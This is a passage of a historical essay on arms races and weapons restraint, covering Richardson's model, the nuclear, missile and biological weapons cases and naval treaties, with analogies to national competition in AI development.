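Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who served in an ambulance unit during the First World War, described this kind of rivalry mathematically. Let *x* and *y* be the armaments of two countries. In his model they change over time as follows:

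d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The terms *ky* and *lx* are each country's reaction to the other's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* are the burden of cost, which grows as a country arms. The terms *g* and *h* are motives that don't depend on the other side's arms, such as ambition or an old grievance.

The race settles down if

*ab* > *kl*

To see why, suppose the first country adds one unit of arms. The second eventually responds by adding *l*/*b* units, and the first responds to those by adding (*k*/*a*) × (*l*/*b*). Each round of reactions is therefore *kl*/*ab* times the size of the one before, so the additions die away if *kl* is smaller than *ab* and keep growing if it is larger.

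For example, let *a* and *b* be 1 and *g* and *h* be 10. If *k* and *l* are both 0.5, each country ends up with 20 units. If they are both 2, both countries keep arming without limit.

The model can also represent a country that restrains itself by holding its arms at a fixed level *X*. The second country's arms then settle at (*lX* + *h*) ÷ *b*. In the stable example, a country that disarmed completely would reduce its rival's arms from 20 units to 10. In the unstable example, a country that froze its arms at 20 would stop the race, but its rival would end up with 50. Someone who says that the rival will build the same amount regardless is claiming that *l* is zero.

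Churchill's promise of two ships for each extra German one corresponds to a *k*/*a* of 2. The naval race could settle only if Germany responded to each extra British ship with less than half a ship of its own. Germany may well have done so, since Tirpitz had written his building programme into law years in advance and was running short of money. By spring 1914 he thought building even more ships would be counterproductive, because it would only help Churchill stay ahead.

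Richardson tested his model on the military spending of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Between 1909 and 1913 their combined spending rose from £199 million to £289 million a year, and the annual increase grew from about £6 million to £50 million. He plotted each increase against the total at the time and found that the four points lay almost exactly on a rising straight line. If the two sides are alike, the model predicts a line with slope *k* − *a*. A rising line means *k* is greater than *a*, so the race is unstable.

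The fit is striking, but it rests on only four points and is poor evidence that the two sides were reacting to each other. If each had armed purely because of growing pressure from its own generals and manufacturers, *k* would have been zero and *a* negative, and the line could have looked the same. The model is also better suited to fleets, which grow a few ships at a time, than to a new kind of weapon that only one side has.

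### The atomic bomb, 1939–1945

Physicists in Britain and the United States, many of them refugees from Hitler, pressed for an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. Their fear was reasonable because chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938 and Germany had some of the world's best physicists. In July 1941 a British committee reported that 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium would be enough for a bomb. President Roosevelt heard about the report that October and told his scientists to go ahead.

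Germany considered building an atomic bomb and essentially decided against it. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway says that in 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what resources he would need. Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the physicists were not serious. Historians still disagree about whether Heisenberg misjudged how much uranium a bomb required, hid what he knew, or was never eager enough to work it out. One estimate puts the whole German project at about 1,000 people, while the American Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 at its peak.

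The Allies did not confirm until late November 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. By early that year British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing only small-scale research, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted firmer proof. He sent a mission called Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, found the evidence in a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg.

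The Manhattan Project did not slow down. In December 1944, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because he had joined only to deter Hitler. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. The first test took place in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan.

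The prediction about Germany was wrong, though Roosevelt was probably right to act on it in 1941. He couldn't have known what Heisenberg would tell Speer, and a bomb in Hitler's hands would have been a catastrophe. Continuing the project after November 1944 is harder to defend as part of a race, because by then the United States had no competitor close to a bomb.

Stalin approved a small Soviet atomic project in September 1942, partly because of reports about German work. As late as May 1945, the project's leaders were asking for only 400 more people for their main laboratory. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash programme, and by 1951 it involved over 600,000 people, many of them uranium miners. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have made progress without stolen American secrets, but more slowly. Someone else would therefore probably have built the bomb eventually if the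 United States had not, but the American bomb gave Stalin a much stronger reason to hurry.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. Most American atomic scientists had estimated in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but Herbert York recalls in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that nearly everyone in government reacted as if the test were a great surprise. Edward Teller and other physicists proposed to respond with a hydrogen bomb, or "Super", in which an ordinary atomic bomb would set off a much larger explosion by fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. They expected it to be up to 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945.

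This is the closest precedent for a country deciding whether to restrain its own AI developers. The United States was ahead, nobody had yet built the weapon, and the government's advisers had to consider what would happen if America held back and its rival did not.

Those advisers were the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Robert Oppenheimer. They met on 29 and 30 October and unanimously opposed an all-out effort to develop the Super, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They did not want to disarm. Their report recommended studying ways to produce more material for atomic bombs, developing battlefield weapons, and continuing research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an ordinary atomic bomb more efficient.

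The committee disagreed about what the United States should promise, and attached two annexes. Six members, including Oppenheimer and the president of Harvard, James Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment never to produce the bomb. They thought it might become "a weapon of genocide", and that giving it up would set an example that limited the "totality of war". They argued that an American programme would not deter the Russians from building the bomb, and that if the Russians ever used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would allow a comparably effective reprisal.

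Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wrote the other annex. They called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the United States could probably detect a test that broke the pledge, even without inspectors. According to the main report, they made American restraint conditional on the Soviet response. Their annex is less definite, since it never says that the United States should build the bomb if the Soviet Union refused. Both annexes relied on the atomic stockpile for safety. The committee was in effect denying premise 2 of the arms-race argument, because it thought coming second would do the United States little military harm.

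Supporters of the hydrogen bomb thought that giving it up would make the United States a second-class power at best, and would amount to surrender at worst. President Truman sided with them on 31 January 1950. According to R. Gordon Arneson, a State Department official, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build it, and when they said yes, he replied that "we have no choice". Four days before the decision, the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, are unsure how much the confession affected Truman's first decision, but think it clearly influenced his order for an all-out programme six weeks later.

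Truman's advisers were right about the Russians. The physicist Igor Tamm and several of his students, including Andrei Sakharov, had been studying a hydrogen bomb since June 1948, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*. *The Race Accelerates* (1996), Goncharov's history based on Soviet documents, reports that the Soviet committee in charge discussed the bomb within four days of Truman's announcement. On 26 February the government ordered two designs to be built. The timing suggests that the announcement sped up the work, but research was already well under way.

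| Date | Country | Test | Power (TNT equivalent) | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1952 | US | Mike | 10 megatons | Hydrogen bomb design, but an 80-ton apparatus that no aircraft could carry |
| November 1952 | US | King | 500 kilotons | Very large atomic bomb, a backup for the Super |
| August 1953 | USSR | RDS-6s | 400 kilotons | Partly fusion, small enough for an aircraft, hard to enlarge |
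| March 1954 | US | Bravo | 15 megatons | Hydrogen bomb that aircraft could easily be adapted to carry |
| November 1955 | USSR | RDS-37 | 1.6 megatons | Full hydrogen bomb, dropped from an aircraft at reduced power |

The three years between Mike and RDS-37 are also evidence about premise 1. The committee's majority had called the hydrogen bomb "a super weapon", and the United States built one well before the Soviet Union did. That lead did not let it dominate the Soviet Union, which already had atomic bombs.

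### York's case for waiting

York had been the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, so he was not a natural opponent of the bomb. He asked what would have happened if Truman had taken the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored his example. He assumed the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs and started its own crash programme after detecting the Soviet test of August 1953.

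In York's "worst plausible" version, the Soviet Union still tests a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955. The American programme, with better computers than in 1950 and more research to build on, succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956, so the Soviet Union might be ahead by a few months. But York points out that turning a successful test into a useful stockpile takes years, and America could produce weapons faster. It would also have had large numbers of atomic bombs, including half-megaton ones like King. Later estimates put the American stockpile at about 2,400 nuclear warheads in 1955 and the Soviet stockpile at about 200.

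York thought that without the American Mike test, the Soviet Union would probably not have had its hydrogen bomb until 1957 or 1958. He argued that Soviet scientists learned from the test that a much better design existed, and that they may have found clues in the fallout about how the design worked. Hirsch and Mathews, who interviewed the physicist Hans Bethe, give the fallout more weight. Bethe told them that a competent group could have worked out from the debris that the fuel had been strongly compressed, which was the key to the design.

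Later evidence from Soviet archives counts against this part of York's case. Wellerstein and Geist (2017), in *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, find no evidence that Soviet scientists had any insight into the American design. They think the Russians reached their design by asking what could compress the 1953 bomb more strongly than chemical explosives. In January 1954, a memo by Sakharov and Yakov Zeldovich proposed using an atomic bomb, but it missed the crucial step of using radiation to do the compressing. Goncharov dates that discovery to March and April 1954, just after news of the Bravo test convinced Soviet scientists that an effective design existed. If he is right, American tests hastened the Soviet bomb even though they didn't reveal the design.

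A more serious problem for York's argument is that the American breakthrough depended on luck. Within months of Truman's decision, new calculations showed that Teller's original design would not work. In a secret history quoted by Hirsch and Mathews, Bethe wrote that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents". One of these was the choice of mechanism for a 1951 test called George, which the United States had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. If Truman had said no, the George test might never have happened. So York cannot simply assume that a programme started in 1953 would have succeeded as quickly as the one started in 1950.

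If the Americans had taken two years longer than York supposed, the Soviet Union would have been the only country with the hydrogen bomb until about 1958. It might have become bolder, and America's allies might have lost confidence. York would presumably answer that the American atomic stockpile could have destroyed Soviet cities without hydrogen bombs. The committee made this argument in 1949, so it doesn't depend on hindsight. But it supports the claim that the United States would have survived much better than the claim that it would have lost nothing.

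Sakharov later raised another objection, writing in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have regarded American restraint as either a trick or a sign of stupidity, and would have pressed on in both cases. This is powerful testimony against the majority's hope that America could lead by example. It does not weaken York's case, which already assumes that the Soviet Union would have pressed on. York thought waiting had a much less than even chance of leading to a successful agreement, but he considered an agreement worth a small risk.

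Fermi and Rabi's proposal has held up better. American scientists detected the August 1953 test, and by September a panel that included Bethe and Fermi had worked out from the debris that the bomb contained enriched uranium and had produced a substantial fusion reaction. So the United States could probably have detected a violation of a pledge not to test, but not the years of laboratory work before a test.

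### The missile gap, 1957–1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched the satellite *Sputnik* on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American politicians soon warned of a "missile gap", and Senator John F. Kennedy made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. Official intelligence estimates gave him plenty of support.

| Date of estimate | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
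|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 within two or three years of the first ten, which were due in 1958–59 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 by mid-1961 |
| June 1961 | 50 to 100 in mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 |

The missile gap in 1961 was in America's favour. The Soviet Union had about four intercontinental missiles ready to fire, while the United States had dozens, as well as missiles on submarines.

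The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. But his first intercontinental missile was enormous, expensive and slow to fuel, so he deployed very few and waited for a better one. American U-2 spy planes had failed to find the expected launch sites, but they had covered only part of the country. From August 1960, satellites photographed much more of it, and estimates of the Soviet missile force fell sharply.

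The American build-up continued after the reason for it had gone. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that he could find no missile gap. The administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, 54 Titan IIs and 41 missile submarines. McNamara reportedly said that 1,000 was the smallest number of Minutemen he could propose without Congress tearing him apart.

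The Soviet Union overtook the United States in the number of intercontinental missiles around 1970. By then it had watched the Americans build a huge force and had been forced to back down over Cuba. The predictions of 1957 were badly wrong about the date, and they may have helped bring about the Soviet force they described.

### Action and reaction, or domestic causes

In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara blamed the nuclear build-up on what he called the "action-reaction phenomenon", in which each side prepared for the worst the other might do and the other responded to those preparations. He admitted that the United States would not have built so many weapons if it had known the Soviet Union's actual plans. In the same speech he announced an anti-missile system that he had long resisted, and many observers attributed the decision to pressure from Congress.

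Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, attacked this account in two articles in *Foreign Policy* in 1974. He found that the Pentagon's annual forecasts since the early 1960s had usually underestimated how many missiles the Soviet Union would deploy. American spending on strategic weapons, adjusted for inflation, had also fallen while Soviet forces were growing. If overestimates and mutual fear had driven the competition, the forecasts should have been too high and American spending should have risen. In the title of the second article, he called the two countries rivals but denied that they were in a race. In 1979 Harold Brown, another defence secretary, gave the popular version of this argument: "when we build, they build; when we cut, they build".

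Wohlstetter was right about the forecasts he examined, but he started too late to include the missile gap, the largest overestimate. Missiles also take years to design and build. Those the Soviet Union deployed in the late 1960s could have been a response to American decisions of 1961, even though American spending had fallen by the time they appeared. Such delays make it very difficult to tell whether a country is reacting to its rival or would have built the weapons anyway.

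Other scholars look for causes inside each country, such as armed services that compete for money, manufacturers that want orders, and politicians who fear looking weak. The four cases partly support this view. Tirpitz's career depended on his fleet, and Congress influenced the number of Minuteman missiles. A research note in *International Security* found that Soviet writers did not mention Truman's 1950 decision as a stimulus for their own hydrogen bomb, and that Soviet decisions seemed to come from internal pressures, although each country's choices also influenced the other's. But Britain had an explicit policy of tying its shipbuilding to Germany's, and the Soviet atomic project grew enormously after Hiroshima.

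Restraint slows a rival only to the extent that the rival is reacting to what we do, which is also why it matters whether we call AI an arms race or an innovation race. Even when a rival will build a weapon anyway, it doesn't follow that we should build it too. York accepted that the Soviet Union would build it anyway and disputed only how much harm would result.

Scholars have argued about whether arms races cause wars. Michael Wallace (1979) studied 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Of the 28 that came during an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71. Critics objected that he had counted each world war many times, once for each pair of countries. Paul Diehl (1983) corrected for this and measured arms races differently. He found that 3 of 12 disputes during a mutual build-up led to war, compared with 10 of 74 without one. With so few cases,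 that difference is too small to prove much.

Even a strong correlation between arms races and war would be hard to interpret, because countries that expect a war have good reason to arm for it. The naval race between Britain and Germany worsened their relations before 1914, but the war began with a crisis in the Balkans. The political scientist Samuel Huntington argued in 1958 that races to build more weapons are more dangerous than races to build better ones. In his view, each important invention gives both sides a fresh start, as the *Dreadnought* did, so neither can easily build up a decisive lead. Superintelligence would break this pattern if it gave one side a decisive advantage, as some people expect.

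## Weapons limits adopted alone and by treaty

President Truman rejected the advice not to develop the hydrogen bomb, so nobody knows how the Soviet Union would have responded to American restraint. In other cases governments did hold back, alone or by treaty, and we know a good deal about how their rivals responded.

People who cite these cases often confuse whether the rival cheated with whether its cheating harmed the state that held back. A rival that secretly keeps a forbidden weapon has cheated, but it has harmed the other state only if that state is worse off than it would have been with the weapon. A state may give up a weapon because it has a better one.

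### Osgood's graduated steps

The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a method of acting alone in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He thought that each side in the Cold War saw its own weapons as defensive and the other's as aggressive, so any offer at the negotiating table looked like a trick. His remedy was a series of small conciliatory steps, which he called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension-reduction, or GRIT. A state that follows his method keeps to these rules:

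- It announces each step in advance, as part of a declared policy of reducing tension.
- It takes the step on schedule, in a way that the rival can check.
- It invites the rival to respond, but doesn't make the step depend on a promise.
- It continues for some time even if the rival does nothing at first.
- It takes larger steps if the rival responds, and resists firmly if the rival tries to exploit them.
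- It always keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to defend itself.

The last rule separates Osgood's method from unilateral disarmament. The essay *Unilateral Initiatives* makes the same distinction, describing an initiative as considerably less sweeping than disarmament. The Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today* adds that if the rival didn't respond, the United States could reverse its steps without major harm to its security.

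In a stag hunt, each side will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. A state could build that trust by taking limited steps alone, provided it would not be badly harmed if a rival exploited them. Letting foreign observers watch a safety test might meet that condition. Giving up a lead in building the first superintelligence would not, if that system really would let its owner dominate everyone else.

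Psychologists later tried the method in laboratory games, and volunteers generally cooperated more with an opponent who used it. But the volunteers had little to lose, so the behaviour of governments is a better test.

### The test moratorium, 1958–1961

Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests. It had just finished a large series and the United States was about to begin one, so the halt required little sacrifice from Moscow and embarrassed Washington.

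The Americans went ahead with their test series. On 22 August, President Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same, and the three countries agreed to start negotiations on 31 October for a permanent ban. All three hurried through more tests before the moratorium, which lasted from November 1958 until September 1961. A unilateral step had drawn a response within five months, though the process did not quite follow the approach Osgood would later recommend.

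The negotiators could not agree on how to verify a ban. Scientists from both sides had concluded in 1958 that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and who would decide when a suspicious tremor warranted an inspection. New American data then suggested that telling underground tests from earthquakes was much harder than the scientists had thought. The data were misleading, but they strengthened the opponents of a ban. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* counts 353 meetings before the Soviet delegation walked out in January 1962.

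Inspections would also have undercut Khrushchev's boasts about missiles. He later wrote that if he had let inspectors in, "they would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". A state that is behind may therefore refuse inspection even if it intends to keep the agreement.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing. Two months later it set off a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest man-made explosion ever. The Soviet negotiator, Semyon Tsarapkin, said that the United States had been ahead and Moscow could not let it keep the advantage. Kennedy ordered underground tests on 5 September. "We have no other choice", he said in his *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests* (1961), much as Truman had said of the hydrogen bomb.

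The Soviet Union had not strictly broken an agreement. Eisenhower had declared at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing, and Moscow announced its decision before it tested. But the Soviets must have prepared for months while their diplomats were still negotiating. The Americans were not ready to respond with atmospheric tests of their own, and did not conduct any until April 1962.

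U.S. officials disagreed about whether this delay had harmed the country. The military chiefs had argued from the start of Kennedy's presidency that the moratorium was holding back new weapons and endangering the United States. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, saw military benefits in atmospheric testing but didn't think refraining from it would endanger American security. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, also doubted that the West had to respond in kind. Wiesner was probably right, since the United States was well ahead in missiles and bombers. It lost some progress and a few months' notice because of the moratorium, but it kept its deterrent.

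In January 1963 Kennedy postponed underground nuclear tests while talks continued. But he said in his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963) that the country would stay ready to resume at any time and had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium".

### Kennedy's halt to atmospheric tests, 1963

On 10 June 1963, in a speech at American University, Kennedy said that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Khrushchev called the speech the best by any American president since Roosevelt. Eight weeks later, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

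Supporters of Osgood's theory regard this as its great success. The Belfer Center says the halt led directly to the treaty, and lists other steps the two sides matched, including cuts to defence budgets, troops in central Europe and the production of nuclear material for weapons. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni analysed some of these steps at the time in "The Kennedy Experiment".

The halt required very little sacrifice, because the United States had completed a series of atmospheric tests the previous November and the Soviet Union had finished its own in December. In the same speech Kennedy announced that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, so the halt can't explain why the talks took place. The idea for the treaty also predated the halt, since the United States had proposed a ban limited to these environments in 1959, 1961 and 1962.

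Khrushchev had other reasons to accept the treaty in 1963. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments. He was also quarrelling with China, which was working on its own bomb, and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty to isolate Beijing. The speech and the halt probably made agreement easier by reducing tension, as Osgood would expect, but it is impossible to say how much.

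The treaty succeeded where earlier talks had failed because it left out underground tests. To verify a ban on those, the Americans had wanted 20 inspections a year, then eight to ten, and Kennedy was willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev had offered two or three but later withdrew the offer. An atmospheric explosion spreads radioactive debris across borders, so it could be detected without sending inspectors into the Soviet Union.

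American opponents of a test ban argued something like premise 4, that a country loses its lead by regulating. In April 1963 the military chiefs insisted that the United States could stay ahead in all areas of nuclear weapons technology only by testing vigorously in every environment. McNamara, the defence secretary, replied that the country would run a greater risk without a test ban than with one. A government considering a law on AI likewise has to weigh the risk of passing it against the risk of not passing it. The chiefs accepted the treaty once Kennedy promised to keep testing underground and improve the monitoring, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

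The treaty did little to limit the arms race, because both superpowers went on developing weapons through underground tests, but it worked well as a protection against fallout. Burr and Montford cite a 2001 government study that tentatively linked fallout from tests in the 1950s to more than 11,000 American deaths from cancer. Each superpower had been harming its own citizens as well as those of other countries, so each had a reason to stop regardless of what the other did. France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere for years, but their arsenals were too small to give either superpower enough reason to abandon the treaty.

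### Nixon and biological weapons, 1969–1992

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence. It destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972. Nixon's advisers had concluded that the weapons, though effective, offered no compelling military advantage. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, says that secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. It suggests that Nixon wanted poorer countries to believe the weapons didn't work, since cheap germs might offset America's nuclear arsenal.

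Britain proposed an international ban, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. The British draft had banned research and provided for on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions.

The Soviet Union was already preparing to violate the Biological Weapons Convention. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of their own programme at the end of 1971. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight of these were factories that could together begin making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990 the Soviet Union had fully tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

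The Soviet programme dated from 1928, when no other country had one, so Nixon's decision did not start it. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes its expansion largely to General Yefim Smirnov and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov. Soviet biology had fallen far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had suppressed genetics, and Ovchinnikov seems to have seen a weapons programme as the quickest way to pay for catching up. He reportedly said that nobody in the Central Committee would give scientists money for ten new drugs, but that one new weapon would win them full support.

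Soviet officials also refused to believe that the Americans had stopped. A delegation toured former American weapons laboratories in August 1972, and its leader complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme continued. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known this was false, but the claim was hard to disprove because the United States could have moved the work to universities and private companies. Sakharov's prediction that Soviet leaders would see American restraint as a trick was therefore plausible, although in this case some of them had an interest in believing it was one.

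The FBI and the US Army had been feeding Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent passed on claims that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year.

Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history of the programme, wrote that the deception may have led to a huge expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. Both could be true if the Soviets would have violated the convention anyway but the false reports made anthrax a higher priority. The Central Committee documents he had never mention the deception, but they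 date from 1986 to 1992, so they reveal little about a decision made in 1971.

The West obtained firm evidence only in 1989, when a senior scientist defected to Britain. American and British leaders and officials then raised the matter with Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as 15 times between May 1990 and July 1991. Gorbachev knew about the programme but denied it. Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but talks on opening Russia's military laboratories collapsed in 1996, and Putin's government went back to denying that the programme had ever been offensive.

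The Soviet Union plainly cheated on an enormous scale, but it is harder to show that this harmed the United States. Leitenberg says that the Soviet bombers and munitions designed to deliver biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. He also says that he and Zilinskas found no evidence of a biological warhead for an intercontinental missile. The targets would have been China and Europe, including American forces in Europe.

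Those forces were in some danger, but an American stock of germs would have done little to protect them, because the United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation and the convention let it keep working on vaccines and other defences. Keeping an offensive programme might have helped it understand Soviet capabilities better, which could have mattered in a war, but no such war took place. The Soviet programme's best-known victims were Soviet citizens, at least 66 of whom died after anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk in 1979.

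The case is therefore good evidence that a determined government can break a treaty that has no verification for years, but it does little to show that Nixon should have kept the weapons. The result might be very different for a weapon that nuclear forces could not deter or answer.

### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines, and take its strategic bombers off alert. He committed to these steps without waiting for a treaty, but asked the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on 5 October with similar withdrawals and a one-year halt to nuclear testing. The two announcements covered many thousands of warheads, and an equivalent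 treaty would probably have taken years to negotiate.

Bush had reason to hurry. Hardliners had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. The American weapons had also lost much of their purpose. Many were artillery shells and short-range missiles meant to stop a Soviet advance through Germany, but by 1991 Germany had reunified and the Soviet army was leaving.

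The announcement followed Osgood's rules closely, except that the opening step was very large. But Osgood designed his method for rivals who deeply distrusted each other, and by 1991 relations were already better than they had been for decades. The case is strong evidence that unilateral steps can be faster than a treaty when both governments want the same thing, but it doesn't show that they can make hostile governments want the same thing.

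Neither announcement provided for inspections, and American officials have since accused Russia of keeping weapons it had promised to eliminate. Independent estimates give Russia between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range warheads, compared with about 200 for the United States. Some analysts think this imbalance lets Russia threaten its neighbours more effectively. But the withdrawals removed thousands of Soviet warheads when thieves or rebels might have seized them, and the United States kept ample other nuclear forces. It would therefore be hard to argue that Bush's decision left Americans less safe, even though Russia may well have cheated.

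### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning new fleets of battleships that none of them could easily afford. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington in November 1921 by proposing to scrap 30 American capital ships, built or under construction. He then named the British and Japanese ships that should also be scrapped. Unlike Churchill's naval holiday, the offer came from a government that could outbuild all the others, and it specified exactly what that government would give up.

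The resulting treaty set limits on the total tonnage of capital ships that each country could eventually keep.

| Country | Capital ships (tons) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,000 | 5 |
| Britain | 525,000 | 5 |
| Japan | 315,000 | 3 |
| France | 175,000 | 1.67 |
| Italy | 175,000 | 1.67 |

With a few exceptions, the parties also agreed to build no new capital ships for ten years. A new ship could weigh at most 35,000 tons and carry guns of at most 16 inches. The treaty had separate limits for aircraft carriers.

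Navies had measured the weight of their ships in different ways, so the treaty adopted a common measure, "standard displacement", which counted the ship with its crew, ammunition and stores but without fuel. If fuel had counted, countries whose ships had to cross oceans would have used up part of their allowance on it.

Japan wanted 70 per cent of the American total rather than 60. American codebreakers learned from Japanese diplomatic messages that Japan would accept 60 if necessary, so Hughes held out for that figure. Japan obtained a promise that the United States and Britain would not strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. It could remain strong near home because, although it had fewer ships than the Americans, it had much shorter distances to cover.

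The limits on battleships held for about 14 years, partly because a battleship took around three years to build in a shipyard that foreign attachés could watch. But the treaty had no inspectors, and a ship's weight was hard to judge by eye. Several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded their 10,000-ton limit, some by more than a tenth.

Navies also competed in areas the treaty did not limit. It capped the size of individual cruisers but not their number, so navies built many at the maximum size until another treaty limited them in 1930. Japanese nationalists came to see the ratio as an insult. In December 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it would leave the treaty, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. Japan then built two battleships of about 65,000 tons and hid one behind rope screens in Nagasaki.

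The treaty did not prevent the Pacific war, and critics rightly blame it for leaving American bases in the Philippines and Guam exposed. The complaint about cheating on cruisers is weaker, because until the mid-1930s Congress kept the American navy smaller than the treaty allowed.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department asked a panel of experts, led by David Lilienthal and including Robert Oppenheimer, how to control atomic energy internationally. The panel doubted that inspectors could police national nuclear industries, because the same plant could make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, and inspectors would have to prove which its owner intended.

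The Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority should own the world's uranium mines and run all the dangerous plants. Countries could use less dangerous materials and reactors under licence. A nation that ran its own enrichment plant would be in violation, whatever the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among different countries, so that a country that seized the plants on its territory would alert the others without gaining a large advantage.

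The financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. He added that violators should face swift punishment and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The United States would give up its bombs, but only in stages after the controls were working.

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order five days later. All countries would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and would discuss controls separately. The Soviet Union also rejected the loss of its veto and objected to foreigners owning mines and plants on its territory. In December, the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan never took effect.

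The disagreement over timing would have been hard to settle even between friendlier governments, because each side's plan left the other exposed during the transition. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and stop its own work while the Americans still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have had to destroy their bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building any. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll that July, which did not help the negotiations.

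Baruch's changes probably weren't decisive, because Stalin had already begun a crash programme and was unlikely to accept any plan that left only the Americans knowing how to make a bomb. If the leader in AI today offered to stop once its rivals had opened their laboratories, it could expect them to refuse too.

### What separates success from failure

Five conditions help explain these results. Restraint is easier if the weapon has little military value, if outsiders can see a violation, if few parties have to agree, if the technology has little civilian use, and if cheating by one party does little harm to the others.

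| Case | Military value | Visibility | Parties that mattered | Civilian use | Cost of being cheated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | High | High | Five | None | Low at first | Limits held for 14 years |
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Very high | Medium | Two | Potentially large | High | No agreement |
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Medium | High | Two or three | Very little | Low | Superpowers complied |
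| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low for nuclear powers | Very low | Many | Large | Low for nuclear powers | Large-scale cheating |
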